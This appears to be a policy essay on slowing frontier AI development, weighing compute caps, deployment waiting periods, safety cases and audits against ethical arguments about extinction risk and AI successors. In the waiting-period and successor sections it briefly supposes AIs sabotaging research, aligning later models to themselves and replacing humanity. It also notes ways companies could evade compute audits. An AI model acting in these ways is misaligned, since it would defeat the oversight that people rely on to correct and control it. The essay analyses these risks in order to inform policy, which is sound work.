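American companies face a similar dilemma among themselves. An agreement to slow down could resolve it but may be illegal, because antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to sell less or improve their products more slowly. The Associated Press reported that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one.

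The lawsuit that consumers filed in September over an alleged slowdown agreement could make executives more careful about what they say to each other, whatever the court decides. Hanley and Rao oppose an antitrust exemption and offer their alternative structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provides better leadership. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety methods or warn each other about incidents. It is less likely to protect an agreement to delay better products, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

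Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves without an agreement, since each only reacts to what it sees its rival doing. American courts generally allow that, though they can infer a secret agreement from other evidence. But the companies would have to see each other's unreleased models, and sharing such information between competitors can raise antitrust problems. They could instead report to a regulator, which would publish only what others needed to know. Congress could avoid most of these problems by requiring every American company to meet the same limits, but those limits would not apply in China.

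## Disagreements that evidence would not settle

Even if every company and country agreed to move at the same speed, they would still have to choose that speed. People who shared the same forecasts could choose differently because they disagree about whose lives count, how large a risk is worth taking, or who has the right to take it.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who already exist, while his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* begins with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If humans settled it and each star supported ten billion people, we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling it. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

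Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because 1% of a future that lasts a billion years is 10 million years.

Matthew Barnett, the accelerationist who tested GPT-4's ethics, says in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) that he would refuse to delay AI by ten years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who counts only the living and someone who counts everyone equally would decide differently on this trade, and the table shows the results for each. It assumes that AI would prevent all of today's 62 million deaths a year, and that humanity could last a billion years if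 it avoids extinction, with 10²³ people living in each century.

| | Only people alive now | Everyone who might live |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved on average by lowering the risk one point | 80 million | 10²⁸ |
| Lives lost through ten years' delay | 620 million | 10²² |
| Smallest fall in risk that justifies the delay | 7.75 points | A millionth of a point |
| Choice | Build now | Wait |

Like Tomas and Leila in the earlier example, these two people disagree only about whose lives count. A compromise is hard to find. Even if each future person counted for a billionth as much as a living one, waiting would still be clearly better. Someone could instead give humanity's survival a fixed value, in addition to the value of the lives of people now alive. On these numbers, they would wait if they valued survival at more than 54 billion lives, nearly seven times the present population.

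The strongest objection to counting only the living is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. *Eigenism* (2026) gives the example of a society that recklessly uses up its resources. Its policy changes which people meet and have children, so those who struggle in the depleted world a century later would never have been born under a better policy. The policy has not made any of them worse off, yet it seems wrong. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Extinction seems different because nobody would live on after those who die.

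Counting everyone equally has a problem too, because it can require almost any sacrifice from living people for a tiny reduction in risk. *Eigenism* rejects this and proposes that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. That matches how most people treat their families, but it does not determine how many years of delay would be justified for the sake of distant descendants.

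### How big a gamble is worth taking

People who agree on whose lives count may still disagree about how much risk to accept for a given benefit. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), first released as a working paper in 2023. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% for illustration. He asks how many years people should run the AI before switching it off and keeping the gains.

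The answer depends on what a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. In the United States, government figures for the value of a life imply about $250,000 a year, and the average person consumes about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. Running the AI for one more year therefore has an expected cost of 1% of 6, or 0.06 years of consumption, and a benefit of 0.10. As people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less, so the ratio rises. They should stop when

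v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the ratio at consumption level c, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10.

How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure it with a number, γ. If today's consumption is 1, then

- when γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + log c
- when γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1

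With γ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and the same growth rate and annual risk, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk.

The difference is so large because γ = 2 limits how good life can get, while γ = 1 does not. In the model's units, a year of life is worth 6 today, and with γ = 2 it can never be worth more than 7, even with infinite wealth. A change in the facts can matter just as much. If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already below today's ratio, and people should never switch the AI on with either value of γ.

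Jones also considers a one-time risk that everyone runs when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. It also shows the effect of halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
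|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter much more than wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years do not lose their value in the way extra money does. A cautious person who expects AI only to make people rich would refuse a 10% risk. They would accept it if AI also doubled their life expectancy, but whether AI can do that is a medical question.

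Even the curvature of the utility function is partly a matter of fact, since economists can estimate it from the risks people take. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts it at about 1.5. In Jones's formula, that makes the highest acceptable extinction risk about 10% if AI only speeds up growth, and 34% if it also lengthens lives. But Growiec and Prettner (2025) use the same kind of utility function in *The Economics of p(doom)* and warn that individuals' attitudes to risk need not determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. A person who loses a bet on shares does not harm anyone else. Jones also acknowledges that his model, like Bostrom's, treats a chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people.

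In the model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces the death rate. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth, discounting the future much less lowers the limit from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too and more people would be alive at any time.

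Jones's paper and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* seem to contradict each other because they compare different choices. Jones compares using AI with never using it, while Bostrom compares moving faster with moving more safely towards the same future. A person could accept a 91% risk if the alternative was to go without AI forever, and still want to wait if waiting lowered the risk. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model online to include the option of a pause. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

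In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later assumed that companies will build AI anyway and asked how much safety is worth, a question that people with different attitudes to risk can agree on more easily. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person. Most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk, and the average justified amount is above 8%, even with no weight on future generations. But according to Gilson (2026), the best amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was negligible or the spending would not have reduced it.

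### Whether AI successors would be a loss

*Astronomical Waste* is about disasters that end intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Barnett thinks its argument holds for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and could settle the galaxies themselves. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He thinks it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but that most of the long future would remain. If he is right, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives instead of 10²⁸, and the ten-year delay is no longer worth it, even to someone who counts future lives.

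Many safety advocates reason from an impartial ethics, in which a life does not count for more because of who lives it. If AIs can be happy, this ethics gives no automatic preference to humans. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a number, λ, to represent how much AIs' own consumption counts. Economists would multiply the value of that consumption by λ and add the result to human welfare. At λ = 0, AIs that use resources for their own ends are parasites, and at λ = 1 they are humanity's successors. Two economists with the same forecast of what AIs will consume could disagree about whether the outcome is a catastrophe or a success because they chose different values of λ.

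Some people in the field welcome AI successors to humanity. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking this position, quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton saying that "we should not resist succession". Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally better, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and people who are comfortable with extinction aren't necessarily working towards it. Barnett himself is worried about replacement.

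David Denkenberger, replying to Barnett, argued that the long run could be ignored only if an AI future were almost exactly as valuable as a human one. He is right about the arithmetic, since with the numbers in the first table, an AI future worse by more than one part in a million would justify the ten-year delay. But if it were better by that much, an impartial person would have a reason to let the takeover happen. The impersonal view therefore supports caution only if human control leads to a better future, and AI Frontiers warns that some people at AI companies may conclude that it doesn't.

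Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans will eventually lose control, the delay gains only a period of human rule that is short on a galactic timescale. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but said that even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it would be enormously valuable. On the figures used here, that chance is worth 10²¹ lives. Someone who thinks such tiny probabilities should not decide anything will not be persuaded, because their disagreement is about how to make decisions rather than about AI.

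What AIs would value is partly a question of fact. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that many people picture a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. He expects real AIs to be more like people, since they learn from what people write. Dylan Richardson, a reader, thought their minds might be much stranger, perhaps with only brief bursts of experience, and that they might never build a civilization. Toby Tremlett pointed out that a terrorist might use AI to make a virus that kills everyone before AIs could maintain themselves. With nobody left to run the power stations, the AIs would stop too, and humanity would have no successors.

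On most impartial views, such successors would also need to be conscious for their lives to matter. Barnett quotes Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland without children", which describes a rich and busy world with nobody in it to enjoy it. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains should produce experiences that matter. Whether an AI is conscious is a factual question, but it may be as hard to settle as a disagreement about values, because researchers do not agree on what evidence would answer it. An AI trained on human writing would describe feelings whether or not it had any, so its descriptions alone would not settle the question.

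People can also object to being replaced by AIs without claiming that humans are worth more. One participant in the discussion of *Why I am not a successionist* complained about theories that ignore living people's wish not to be replaced. Similarly, parents can leave their house to their children without believing that their children are better than the neighbours', though a strict utilitarian would call this favouritism.

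Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman have suggested a compromise in which AIs with a great capacity for happiness receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. The human share of the Virgo Supercluster would still be a billion stars, by the count in *Astronomical Waste*. AI Frontiers objects that nobody could guarantee the split, and that people who suggest it have shown they would choose the AIs over humans if they could not have both. The second objection seems unfair to anyone who would insist on human survival first, but it is a good reason to ask supporters of the split whether they would insist on that.

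### Who may impose the risk

A person might accept Bostrom's or Jones's calculations and still deny that an AI company has the right to act on them. Häggström's demand for consent is one form of this objection. AI Frontiers argues that a small group has no right to gamble with the future of civilization, and that it is undemocratic to guide AI by an ethics that most people reject.

AI Frontiers suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government could block the influence of employees with utilitarian beliefs. Under this remedy, officials would judge researchers by their moral philosophy and gain more control over a very powerful technology. Someone who fears concentrated power might prefer to leave the researchers alone.

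Barnett starts from a presumption of liberty. He argues that society can be cautious only by using coercion, and that the freedom to innovate has lifted billions of people out of poverty. The usual case for this freedom is weaker when innovators endanger people who never agreed to take part than when they risk their own money or safety. Nobody can opt out of extinction or a worldwide ban, so requiring everyone's consent would rule out both risking extinction and imposing a ban. The disagreement is therefore about who gets to choose for everyone else.

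American polls suggest that a democratic decision would favour caution. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. That autumn, 64% of adults in a survey by the Future of Life Institute said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, which is a reason to give Gallup's survey more weight.

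Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and Gallup asked people to choose between speed and rules without mentioning cures. A better question would specify the trade-off, for instance by asking whether people would accept a five-year delay in a cancer treatment to lower the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. Pollsters could also ask what risk people would take for themselves and what risk they would let a company impose on others. A large difference between the answers would show that people care about consent as well as the size of the risk.

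The result may also depend on who votes. In Jones's model, richer people have more to lose and less to gain. Suppose γ is 2 and the AI that raises consumption by 10% a year has a 2% yearly risk of killing everyone. The average American, who values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, should refuse to run it at all. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and should accept. If the gains reached poor countries, a world vote might therefore approve an AI that an American vote would reject. Poor people might also doubt that the gains would reach them, and a vote would not separate that doubt from their attitude to risk.

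People who agree about the risk of extinction can still disagree about policy because some fear concentrated power more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict AI treaty would lower the chance of extinction by five percentage points but raise the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by the same amount. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be worse than extinction should oppose the treaty, while someone who thinks people might still live worthwhile lives under the dictatorship should support it. In practice, they would probably argue about how likely the dictatorship was, because that is easier to discuss than which outcome is worse.

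### Facts that look like values, and values that look like facts

Barnett favours fast AI development because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. These are factual claims, although he presents his essay as a rejection of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. He says he would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten percentage points. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worth it whenever it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. Good evidence that a year of safety research removes two points of risk should therefore change his mind without any appeal to future generations.

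Even Barnett's objection to longtermism rests partly on a claim about forecasting. He argues that nobody can predict how a decision made today will affect people in the distant future, not that those people are worthless. Another reader, Charlie Guthmann, replied that some long-run effects are easier to predict than others. An observer five million years ago could not have foreseen cities, but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees. Guthmann also thought that Barnett, who doubted predictions of AI's harms, was too confident about its benefits, given how long drug trials take.

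Conversely, risk estimates can make a disagreement about values look like one about facts. Imagine two researchers who both see a 9% chance that thriving AIs will replace humanity and a 1% chance that all intelligent life on Earth will die out. One counts replacement as an existential catastrophe and reports a risk of 10%. The other regards the AIs as worthy successors and reports 1%. If a survey asked only about existential catastrophe, their answers would differ tenfold even though their forecasts are identical. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", meaning threats to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", meaning threats to humans.

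## What a policy that is both fast and careful would need

People can support the same policy for different reasons. Someone who wants cures soon and someone who cares most about the distant future might both accept a brief slowdown that achieves something and lets companies keep selling today's AI. Both would want to know what triggers the slowdown, what happens during it and what ends it. Without those details, the person who wants cures may fear that it will become permanent, and the other may fear that it will never start.

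Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists three abilities that safe development depends on: building new capabilities safely, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when necessary. A combined policy needs all three and also has to protect the benefits of AI. That suggests six conditions:

1. Companies know in advance which event or measurement will make them slow down.
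2. Outsiders can check that they have done so.
3. Somebody has a plan for using the extra time.
4. People keep the AI they already use, and its benefits continue to spread.
5. Rivals who do not slow down cannot simply take the lead.
6. Companies know what would allow them to speed up again.

As the think tank IFP defines pacing, policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as running existing models for customers and developing new applications.

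A trigger for slowing down can come too late. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project imagines a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff. Even if he knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than he expects. Westover thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' security lapses are already reason enough to slow down. A trigger based on Anthropic's own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research would also have gone off by now.

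### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, also called a deployment lag, a company's researchers can't use its newest model to build later ones. The rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether the new model is dangerous, and customers could start using the model before the researchers do. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The wait makes little difference while AI improves slowly, because a two-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. If six months of improvement doubled the speed of research, researchers with a two-month-old model would work at 79% of the speed they could reach with the newest one. If one month of improvement doubled it, they would work at only 25%. The restriction therefore slows research most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to limit it.

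In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested waiting perhaps nine months. They argued that this would also delay when AIs could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

Enforcing any such wait means finding out what a company's staff use its models for. A company could also get around the wait by selling its new model to a startup that does AI research with it, and then buying the results.

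### Caps on research compute, and how to audit them

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a slowdown could give the public more AI in the short run.

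The United Nations (2025) points out that inspectors can measure compute by operations per second, memory or the number of connected devices, and that few companies have much of it. There is also some evidence that limiting compute slows AI progress. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete. The predicted relationship between training compute and time horizon held in two families of language models from 2024. AI did little AI research then, so the relationship may not hold as well now.

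Larsen and Dean propose a system of audited disclosures with four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, how much computing it used and, for research, the code and data involved.
2. It converts different kinds of chips to a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Work that makes models more capable counts towards the cap even if it also helps safety.
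3. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the share of compute for each purpose, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample makes cheating risky. If 6% of the supposedly harmless compute went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 84% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it, and a company could describe a project misleadingly or do the work on chips outside the audit. In the longer version on their website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic method would fail against determined cheating, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%, two-fifths more than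 allowed.

The August proposal avoids some of the need to sort safety research from capability research. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company would then have little reason to pass off valuable capability research as safety work, since its rivals could copy the research. If it did so anyway, Chinese companies could copy the research too.

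Embedded evaluators could read the logs, see which models researchers are using and question the staff. This would not slow anything down by itself, but it would make both a cap and a waiting period easier to enforce. The evaluators could also check the risk assessments that a decision to block a model would depend on.

### How much time each measure would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from four measures. Larsen and Dean estimated it for the cap, and Lifland for the other three.

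| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute capped at 15% | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress expected from self-improvement | Starts in January 2027 |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research; 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model |
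| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |

A rough calculation suggests that a one-year delay from the cap is plausible. If a company cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%, that research would have less than a quarter of its former compute. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, research compute would return to its old level in a little over twelve months. A fixed percentage would therefore delay progress without slowing it permanently. To keep research slow, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the absolute amount of compute. Westover suggests an absolute limit, such as a tenth of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026.

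The six-week delay to pretraining gains little because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, then use the improvements when training starts. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. He also calls the assumption about the longer waiting period generous, since a company could probably avoid restarting the wait for each small update. The estimates for waiting periods are medians with wide uncertainty.

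Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model, so the agreement shows that the calculation can be repeated but is little evidence that the model is right. They conclude that Amodei's waiting period would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

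All these figures depend on AI taking over AI research soon. If Narayanan is right that people will remain the bottleneck, a waiting period would delay progress less, because researchers would lose less by using an older model. A compute cap would still slow them down, because experiments designed by people also need chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) would ideally use both. The cap would have an immediate effect, and the waiting period would limit progress later.

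### Limits on compute or proof of safety

Amodei prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards. In one version of this approach, a company must present a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the argument doesn't convince outside auditors, the company stops development until it has answered their concerns.

The main advantage of a limit on risk is that it rewards companies for becoming safer, which a cap does not. Companies might agree to use a safer method that was ten times less efficient, because it would lower their measured risk. They could also advance quickly whenever they had a strong safety case, which would give people longer to use capable AI for safety research and other good purposes. For these reasons, Lifland and colleagues called a limit on risk their best guess at the ideal system, though they thought it would be hard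 to run well.

Amodei had made a similar case in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing powerful models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may carry passengers. He wanted the power to block a model limited to four risks, with protections against political favouritism. But aviation regulators can draw on decades of crashes and a good understanding of why planes stay up, and nobody has anything comparable for AI.

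Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and they might approve dangerous work. He also argues that a company's methods are a risk as well as its models, because thieves who steal the methods can build what the company has decided not to. He adds that a company gives rivals better evidence of its intentions by slowing down now than by promising to stop later.

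He adds that requiring proof of safety could stop development for too long, delaying the benefits or letting an adversary get ahead. This is consistent with his fear that auditors will be too lenient, because auditors who cannot measure risk well may approve a dangerous model one month and block a safe one the next.

Most of this dispute is about whether auditors can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Researchers could test that by giving auditors a mix of ordinary models and models with planted faults, then counting how many of each they judge correctly. Good results would favour Amodei, though planted faults may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. For now, the case for limiting compute first seems stronger, because auditors can count chip-hours better than they can estimate the chance of losing control. The August proposal follows this order, moving from simple limits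 towards limits on risk. A government could let companies earn a higher cap by passing safety and security tests, which would provide some of the incentive that a plain cap lacks.

### What companies must already do

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees them all.

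The Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only a start. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these dates, the Accord will partly satisfy the verification condition. Its auditors will check whether safety controls work, but not how much compute goes into research.

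Trump had already signed an executive order in June. It asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that employees might have limited access to a model during the 30-day review. If researchers couldn't use the model during the review, it would work like a waiting period twice as long as Anthropic's. But a company that never planned to release a model would have no reason to submit it.

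State laws are binding but require less. The Paypers, a trade news site, summarised two of them in November. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical incidents. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

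Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. They help outsiders see what companies are doing, which any policy would need, but they do not set a point at which a company must slow down. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that unclear definitions in the American and European rules of 2025 could let models used only inside a company escape them. A waiting period with the same gap would fail completely, because its purpose is to restrict internal use.

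A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would go much further. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would combine a cap on research compute with a waiting period from 1 April 2027. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Legislators have not yet set the cap's percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland's group, which advised one of the bill's sponsors, thinks that, optimistically, the bill could gain about a year.

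They also identify several weaknesses. The bill exempts models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less, so companies could do their research with small new models, which may already be better than the large older ones they would otherwise have to use. Independent checks on how companies divide their compute would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, a month after the bill would take effect.

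### Benefits, rivals and speeding up again

A policy can try to be both fast and careful by speeding up the use of AI while slowing the most dangerous research. Amodei worries more that regulators will hold back AI's applications than that they will overlook the risks. Drug candidates, for example, typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity or dosage, so that doctors could benefit as soon as the methods work. Kapoor and colleagues want faster trials for similar reasons.

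Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's roughly ninefold advantage over China in AI compute matters more than a few months' lead in research. If American companies used 15% of their compute for capability research and Chinese companies used 64%, the Americans would still have about twice as much for research in total. But if four American companies split that compute equally, each would have only about half as much as a Chinese project that pooled all of China's chips. Parrack considers that objection and the possibility that export controls will fail. Compute may therefore give the United States time for a slowdown, but talks with China would still matter if the slowdown had to last for years.

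Proposals also differ on how to use the time gained. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S. Westover would have companies secure their systems against hostile governments and develop a science of risk assessment. If that succeeded, auditors could eventually judge safety cases well enough for Amodei's approach to work.

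A waiting period ends by itself unless somebody extends it, but a cap needs a rule for raising it. Leicht describes pacing as speeding up when security and resilience are good and slowing down when institutions cannot keep up. Officials could do something similar with the August proposal, which uses a combined index of AI capabilities to adjust the compute limits. The index would measure how fast AI was advancing, but officials would still need evidence that safety had kept up.

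The policy also needs a default for when officials cannot agree. Safety advocates bear the burden of proof if a cap expires unless officials renew it, while companies bear it if the cap stays until officials lift it. wolajacy, who fears that a pause would be hard to reverse, would presumably want the cap to expire. Grace, who thinks the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little, would want it to stay. A compromise would be to raise the cap a little each year by default and let officials stop the increase if companies failed agreed tests.

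### Three combined positions against the six conditions

Bostrom explains most clearly how the extra time should be used, but says little about who would check on the developers. Buterin's proposed hardware would make a pause easy to verify, but he is vague about what should trigger one. Amodei's proposals come closest to meeting all six conditions. Their main weaknesses are that Congress has not passed the law he wants, nobody has defined what safety gains would be enough to allow a blocked model's release, and his waiting period would probably gain too little time.

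| Condition | Bostrom | Buterin | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for slowing | Developers have a finished system but have not fully deployed it | Liability proves insufficient at a critical moment | A company trains a much more capable model, or capabilities pass a set level without matching safety |
| Verification | Inspections of idle data centres if the United States and China pause together; otherwise unspecified | Chips that need weekly signatures from three international bodies | Embedded evaluators and mandatory outside tests |
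| Use of the time | Test the finished system and use it for safety research | Strengthen defences against hacking, plagues and persuasion | Alignment, safeguards and security |
| Existing benefits | Weaker AI could go on helping medicine | Unaffected until a pause, which would remove most large-scale AI but spare consumer devices | Existing models stay available; regulators approve new drugs faster |
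| Answer to rivals | The leader spends only its lead, or rivals pause together | The same signatures work for every country's machines | One law for American companies, chip export controls and talks with China |
| Speeding up again | When test results are good enough, or more waiting would cost more than it gained | After one or two years | When the waiting period ends, or safety catches up; the tests are still undefined |
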